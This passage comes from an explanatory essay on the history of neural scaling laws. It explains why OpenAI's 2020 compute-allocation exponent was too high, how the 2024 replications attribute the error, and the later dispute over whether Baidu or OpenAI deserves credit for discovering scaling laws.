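Training usually starts with a warmup, in which the learning rate rises from a very low value over the first steps. OpenAI's warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. At small compute budgets, the best amount of training text was close to this or below it, so small models had to use extra text to get through the warmup. That inflated the data requirement at the low end, which made data seem to grow slowly with compute and model size seem to grow quickly. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters.

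OpenAI's schedule lowered the learning rate over 131 billion tokens, but the best runs at these budgets never needed more than 10 billion, by which point their learning rate had fallen by less than 1.5%. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected this fault, yet correcting it changed the exponent by only about 0.03. The correction lowered the loss considerably, so learning-rate decay matters for a model's quality even though it barely affects the best division of compute.

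With OpenAI's batches of 524,288 tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues searched for the best batch sizes and learning rates on models with up to 108 million parameters, then extended the trends to larger models. They also had to adjust the setting that controls how much the AdamW training algorithm smooths its record of recent gradients.

In the reproduction of OpenAI's set-up on RefinedWeb, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters fell from 1,536 to 8 as compute grew. After all the corrections, the ratio stayed between 14 and 16, much as DeepMind's rule predicts.

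Porian and colleagues also kept the tuned settings but reintroduced only two of OpenAI's choices, leaving the final layer uncounted and using a long warmup. The exponent rose to 0.717, close to OpenAI's published 0.73. OpenAI's batch-size correction evidently had much the same effect as tuning, so the uncounted layer and the warmup can account for nearly all of the published gap.

### Where the two explanations differ

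The two teams made almost the same correction to the count. Pearce and Song added the embedding parameters, while Porian and colleagues added the final layer but still left out the input table. In OpenAI's networks, the input and the final layer used the same table, so either correction adds $50{,}257 \times d$ parameters.

The two teams disagree about how much counting explains. In Pearce and Song's simulation, it explains the whole gap between 0.50 and 0.73. In the experiments by Porian and colleagues, it explains a little under half of the fall from about 0.85 to 0.50, and warmup and tuning explain most of the rest. Pearce and Song call the two studies complementary and describe counting as the main, "first-order" cause. Porian and colleagues point out that Pearce and Song missed the warmup problem and used about a thousandth of the compute.

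Their own study is the better guide to how much each fault contributed, because they trained real models at OpenAI's scale with OpenAI's settings. Both teams found that counting had the largest effect and that learning-rate decay had little. The only part of DeepMind's original explanation that still holds is that OpenAI had relied mostly on small models. Every fault on the list has less effect in larger models. The final layer takes a tiny share of their compute, and a fixed warmup is a small part of a long run.

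OpenAI's follow-up study of October 2020 found a similar exponent, but this is not independent support for 0.73 because, as Porian and colleagues note, the follow-up counted parameters the same way and used the same long warmup.

Using the faulty exponent wasted little compute near the sizes OpenAI had tested and more at larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the compute levels of 2023, switching from OpenAI's rule to DeepMind's reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. This assumes that developers had followed OpenAI's rule, which is unknown for many models. By the same estimates, the move from LSTMs to Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

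### Why OpenAI's lines looked straight

The irreducible error should bend a loss curve on logarithmic axes, yet OpenAI's line for model size stayed straight. Counting parameters without embeddings can explain much of this. The table combines Pearce and Song's formula for total parameters with DeepMind's loss equation, using Epoch AI's constants for the latter, and assumes unlimited data.

| Parameters without embeddings | Parameters in total | Slope against total | Slope without embeddings |
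|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.3 million | 0.215 | 0.078 |
| 1 million | 5.7 million | 0.188 | 0.085 |
| 10 million | 20 million | 0.151 | 0.100 |
| 100 million | 122 million | 0.101 | 0.089 |
| 1 billion | 1.05 billion | 0.056 | 0.055 |

The slope against the total parameter count falls steadily to about a quarter of its starting value. Without embeddings, the slope stays between 0.078 and 0.100 over a thousandfold range and drops clearly only near a billion parameters, where OpenAI's data ended. OpenAI's exponent was 0.076. Excluding embeddings flattens the steep end of the curve because, in small models, a tenfold increase in $N$ means a much smaller increase in total parameters. The smallest models in the table are far smaller than any that DeepMind trained, so their exact values are uncertain.

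The same thing happens with compute. Pearce and Song fitted OpenAI's formula, which has no constant term, to their simulated curves and got an exponent of 0.066 or 0.069, depending on the constants used in the simulation. Both are close to OpenAI's uncorrected 0.057, whereas DeepMind's equation, which includes a constant term, implies 0.155 to 0.178. Pearce and Song suggest that OpenAI may have chosen the simpler formula because it fit well.

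Porian and colleagues also found that two of OpenAI's errors nearly cancelled in their runs. The long warmup and large batches made OpenAI's small models worse than they should have been, while leaving out the final layer understated the compute they used. As a result, the curve of best loss against compute was almost the same with the copied settings as with the corrected ones. OpenAI's compute curve could therefore forecast loss fairly well even though its rule for dividing compute between model size and data was wrong. With tuned settings, a power law plus a constant fitted best, with an exponent of about 0.1, twice OpenAI's.

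### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Saunders and colleagues analysed one set of spiking models using three different parameter counts. The models had separate input and output vocabulary tables, which made up 15% to 67% of all parameters.

| What the count includes | Exponent for model size | Tokens per parameter, smallest to largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Layers only, as at OpenAI | 0.75 | 25 to 4.7 |
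| Layers and output table | 0.62 | 9.2 to 4.1 |
| Layers and both tables, as at DeepMind | 0.56 | 4.9 to 3.5 |

The three exponents span most of the gap between OpenAI's exponent and DeepMind's, although they come from the same models and text. All the lines fit equally well, so a researcher can't tell from the quality of the fit which parameter count to use. The exponents are also rough, and the one for the full count ranges from 0.53 to 0.62 depending on which of the four budgets is left out.

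Barkeshli and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary Transformers with two layers and 100 tokens of context. When embeddings weren't counted, the exponents were 0.74 for model size and 0.39 for data. When they were counted, the two exponents were nearly equal. The team didn't need to change the learning-rate schedule, but they suggest that the schedule may matter more in deeper networks. The fit without embeddings is only approximate, because its exponents add up to 1.13 when they should add up to about 1 if compute is $6ND$.

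*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* takes a more general approach, adding a constant to every parameter count in DeepMind's data. Any such constant bends the power law, so the best number of tokens per parameter changes with scale. The study also compares how much the choice of which parameters to count changed the exponent for loss against model size in the two 2024 papers. Including the final layer raised the exponent from 0.07 to 0.15 in Porian and colleagues' data, and including embeddings raised it from 0.14 to 0.37 in Pearce and Song's.

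Pearce and Song recommend reporting total parameters and total compute, but some evidence supports OpenAI's choice to exclude embeddings when predicting loss. *Predictable Scale* (2025), which introduces the Farseer formula, compares fits with and without embeddings. Both predicted loss about equally well near the fitted models. For a larger model, the fit with embeddings was off by 0.029, and the fit without them by less than a quarter of that. This is a single comparison, but it agrees with OpenAI's original reason for excluding embeddings, which was that networks of different depths fall on one line only without them. A laboratory can leave embedding tables out of model size when it forecasts loss, as long as it counts the final layer's arithmetic when it divides a compute budget.

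## How OpenAI cited earlier work, and the dispute over credit

Kaplan and colleagues cited both Baidu papers in January 2020 and didn't claim to have discovered power-law scaling. But their short account of earlier work leaves out Baidu's main result. In late 2024, people again argued over whether Baidu had found scaling laws before OpenAI, and much of the disagreement depends on what they mean by "scaling laws".

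### What OpenAI credited to earlier researchers

The 2020 paper discusses related work in four paragraphs after all the results. Kaplan and colleagues credit Banko and Brill, and also Goodman, with finding power laws between performance and dataset size. They call the two Baidu papers, which they say studied how model size relates to data size, "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature". They add that Baidu found that the data requirement grew faster than model size, while they found that it grew more slowly.

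This credits the wrong work for the data curve. Banko and Brill called their curves log-linear, and Goodman fitted no curve across his data sizes. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu did measure power laws, in language modelling and three other fields, but the discussion never mentions those power laws. A reader who knew only this passage would think that the Baidu team had studied a narrower question and got the opposite answer. In their 2017 study, the Baidu team also described Banko and Brill's curves as power laws, so OpenAI may have taken that reading from them.

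| Earlier work | What Kaplan and colleagues say it found | Place in their account | What they don't mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banko and Brill; Goodman | Power laws between performance and data | Special case, data only | Neither had claimed a power law |
| Hestness and colleagues | How data should grow with model size | Contrast | Power-law learning curves in four fields |
| Komatsuzaki | Power-law training curves and a way to divide compute | Parallel | Model size and data growing equally with compute |
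| EfficientNet | An approximate power law between accuracy and model size | Special case, size only | – |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | A similar equation in size and data | Parallel, published later | A constant for the irreducible error |

Kaplan and colleagues also contrasted their results with EfficientNet, a 2019 family of image classifiers by Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le. Tan and Le multiplied depth and width by different fixed factors at each step, which makes width a power of depth. Kaplan and colleagues reported that for language models this power should be about one, so the ratio of width to depth stays fixed, and that overall size matters far more than shape.

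Kaplan and colleagues call the 2019 paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues "very recent work" in their main text, and add in a footnote that it appeared after OpenAI had completed its own. Rosenfeld's paper came out in September 2019, so OpenAI would have finished roughly four months before publishing. Kaplan and colleagues give no completion date, so this rests on their word. Their reference list contains Rosenfeld's paper twice, once for the main text and once for the footnote, which looks like a late editing slip.

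The closing discussion doesn't mention Baidu's results either. Kaplan and colleagues propose testing their relations on images, audio and video, and say they don't know which of their findings depend on language. Baidu had already partly answered that question for how performance improves with more data, by testing image classifiers and speech recognisers.

### What the reference list leaves out

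According to its reference list, OpenAI's paper cites each of the two Baidu papers on only one page, and the 2018 paper on batch size by McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei on six. These counts are a fair indication of which work the argument relied on, though they don't measure the influence of ideas that someone absorbed years earlier.

The only one of the list's 50 entries from before 2001 is a 1994 study of correlations in literary English. Amari, Seung and Cortes are missing. For theory, Kaplan and colleagues turned to statistics instead, citing a textbook by Larry Wasserman and a paper by Gérard Biau on random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. In models of this kind, the exponent is very roughly one divided by the number of relevant features in the data. OpenAI's data exponent of 0.095 would then imply about ten features. That estimate is too rough to take literally,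 but these models allow small exponents, which the learning-curve theory of the early 1990s did not.

That may excuse leaving out the theorists, but not Cortes and colleagues, who had used learning curves for forecasting much as OpenAI later would. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI knew their paper. Machine-learning researchers seldom cite work that old.

OpenAI's researchers also left out *Deep Speech 2*, which Amodei co-wrote, and OpenAI's own *AI and compute*, which he wrote with Danny Hernandez. The acknowledgements do thank Hernandez. Omitting two of Amodei's publications along with other people's suggests brevity or haste more than an attempt to hide rivals.

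### How the argument revived

In November 2024, as AI companies faced questions about whether larger models still brought worthwhile gains, several accounts of where scaling laws came from appeared within weeks of each other. Asked about the history of scaling on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei said he could describe it only from his own experience. He talked about his time at Baidu, then said OpenAI's early-2020 paper "first showed it", and specified that he meant for language. At a conference the same month, he described himself as "among the first to document the scaling laws", according to Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley*.

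Time magazine divided the credit differently, writing that Baidu researchers had demonstrated predictable gains from more data and computing power in 2017, and that OpenAI noticed the same trend in 2020 and coined the term "scaling laws". Neither claim is quite right, because Baidu never plotted error against compute, and physicists had been writing about scaling laws for decades before two of them led the OpenAI study.

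Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*, a repost of a South China Morning Post article, describes a revived debate over whether Baidu laid the groundwork for large models. The article says that OpenAI usually gets the credit, but that Amodei recalled noticing similar patterns at Baidu in 2014. His informal impression is weak evidence that Baidu came first, and Baidu's 2015 and 2017 publications are much better evidence.

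The story came up again in November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading. Huxiu's *百度最狠前员工* (roughly "Baidu's most ruthless former employee", 2026) traces the early form of scaling laws to Baidu's speech project and says Amodei named them at OpenAI. The contribution notes in the 2020 paper don't support crediting him personally with the name.

Baidu, a Chinese company, deserves credit for paying for the research. But its laboratory was in Silicon Valley, and several of its researchers later worked at American AI companies. Both sides of this argument tend to present it as China against America, which doesn't describe the researchers very well.

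### Three claims to priority

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found power laws in four fields two years before OpenAI published its paper, which covered only language. OpenAI cited the study, so it can't claim it was unaware of the work. The Baidu team's supporters can reasonably call OpenAI's curve relating loss to dataset size a replication with a newer network.

People who did the work see it as a major discovery. Diamos told Kantrowitz, in the Big Technology profile (2025), that it was the most significant he had seen in his life. In his interview with Nutanix, he called it "a repeatable recipe for intelligence". A biography on TWIML AI's *Joel Hestness* page describes Hestness's Baidu work as the first to demonstrate predictable scaling laws for modern deep learning. The word "modern" allows for earlier work at Bell Labs.

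The recipe was incomplete because no equation connected loss to the number of parameters. Diamos also says that the team consulted theorists and eventually understood why the pattern occurs. He doesn't give the explanation in the interview, and the 2017 study doesn't explain the small exponents it found in language.

A laboratory with a fixed number of chips couldn't have used Baidu's curves to decide which model to train. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI provided a way to choose, and GPT-3 then followed their compute trend well beyond the range they had tested. Anyone who thinks a law should predict the results of expensive experiments, at the risk of being wrong, has a good reason to start the history in 2020.

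However, Rosenfeld and colleagues had already published an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. OpenAI was the first to propose a rule for dividing compute between model size and data, but the rule was wrong, so it's awkward to say that OpenAI "discovered" how to allocate compute.

Amari and colleagues derived power-law learning curves in 1992. A year later, Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs used fitted curves to forecast the result of an expensive training run, for the same practical reason as OpenAI. The Bell Labs formula included a floor, the error that remains however much training data is added, which OpenAI's equations of January 2020 lacked.

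This claim is too broad. Cortes and colleagues kept each network at a fixed size while the data grew, and nothing in their work implies that error should keep falling as networks get larger. The classical exponents were also far too steep for language. Although the 1990s work came first, it may not have influenced OpenAI's. Baidu's 2017 study discusses this older theory, so people at OpenAI could have learned of it there, but no document shows that anyone did.

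### Which meaning favours whom

Much of the disagreement disappears once people say which kind of scaling law they have in mind.

| Meaning of "scaling law" | Best claim | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls as a power of the amount of data | Amari and colleagues in theory, Cortes and colleagues in practice | Baidu, for deep networks and for neural language models |
| The same regularity holds across fields and model sizes | Baidu across fields | Rosenfeld and colleagues for size and data together; OpenAI for the range of sizes |
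| An equation divides a compute budget | OpenAI | Komatsuzaki, who had a rule of thumb in 2019; DeepMind, which corrected the exponents |

The middle row is the hardest to judge. Baidu chose model size according to the amount of data, while Rosenfeld and colleagues varied the two independently, on images as well as text. OpenAI tested the widest range of model sizes, but in January 2020 it had results only for text. I would credit Baidu here, because a regularity that appears in speech, images and language is more surprising than one that holds over a wider range of model sizes in text alone. A reader who cares mainly about model size could reasonably choose Rosenfeld or OpenAI.

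Amodei's phrase "first showed it" is wrong in the first sense, because Baidu had results for language in 2017. It is right in the third sense, and also for loss against training compute, which Baidu never measured. He was probably thinking of all three OpenAI trends together, since he and Fridman had just been discussing increasing networks, data and training in step. "Among the first to document" is easier to defend, because it doesn't exclude Baidu and because he had published *Deep Speech 2* in 2015.

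### Why the 2017 paper drew less notice

Specialists still credit Baidu's 2017 paper. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* says that Hestness and colleagues "and soon after" Kaplan and colleagues laid the foundation of the field. A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article *Neural scaling law* calls the 2017 paper a common reference point. Writers for general readers more often begin with OpenAI. *Can bigger-is-better ‘scaling laws’ keep AI improving forever?*, from The Conversation, dates the first observation of scaling laws for large language models to 2020.

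Part of the reason may be Baidu's audience. O'Reilly's *Joel Hestness* (2018), an entry in an AI conference programme, introduced Hestness as a systems research scientist whose earlier work was on processor design. The 2019 follow-up appeared at a symposium on parallel programming, where people who design language models don't usually look for ideas. Still, OpenAI found the 2017 paper, which was freely available online.

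Researchers' expectations may have mattered too. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), most AI researchers before the 2020s looked to new network designs for progress. Baidu found that a better design lowers the curve without making it steeper, which gave these researchers little encouragement. But expectations were much the same when OpenAI published in January 2020, so they can't by themselves explain the difference between the two papers.

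GPT-3 is a more convincing explanation. It came out soon after the scaling-laws paper, and Kantrowitz reports that OpenAI had given the project 50–60% of its compute, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. Readers could connect the equations with a system that wrote code and translated text. Several OpenAI researchers went on to found Anthropic, and one of them, Jack Clark, recalls that success felt inevitable partly because "We've done scaling laws." Baidu had no demonstration comparable to GPT-3, and nobody of similar prominence built a company around its result.

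The other possible reasons OpenAI's paper drew more attention than Baidu's are conjecture. OpenAI's title contained a short name, "scaling laws", that other people could reuse. Its experiments used Transformers, while Baidu's language models were recurrent networks, which had gone out of fashion by 2020. OpenAI also recommended building larger models, which laboratories could start doing at once. Baidu's small exponents probably don't explain much, since OpenAI's were nearly as small. Separating these causes would require tracing who cited each paper before and after GPT-3 came out.

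The greater attention has also brought OpenAI more of the blame. In July 2026, Wallstreetcn reported on an essay by Diogo Almeida, a former OpenAI researcher, who attributes the error in the 2020 allocation rule to a bug. The article's headline, *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, announces a bug in the original scaling law and a huge amount of wasted compute. Sander Dieleman of DeepMind shared the essay and said the error had probably led the industry to waste a great deal of compute on oversized, undertrained models. The article puts much of the blame on OpenAI's learning-rate schedule, which made training appear to level off, but experiments by Porian and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that the schedule explains little of the error.
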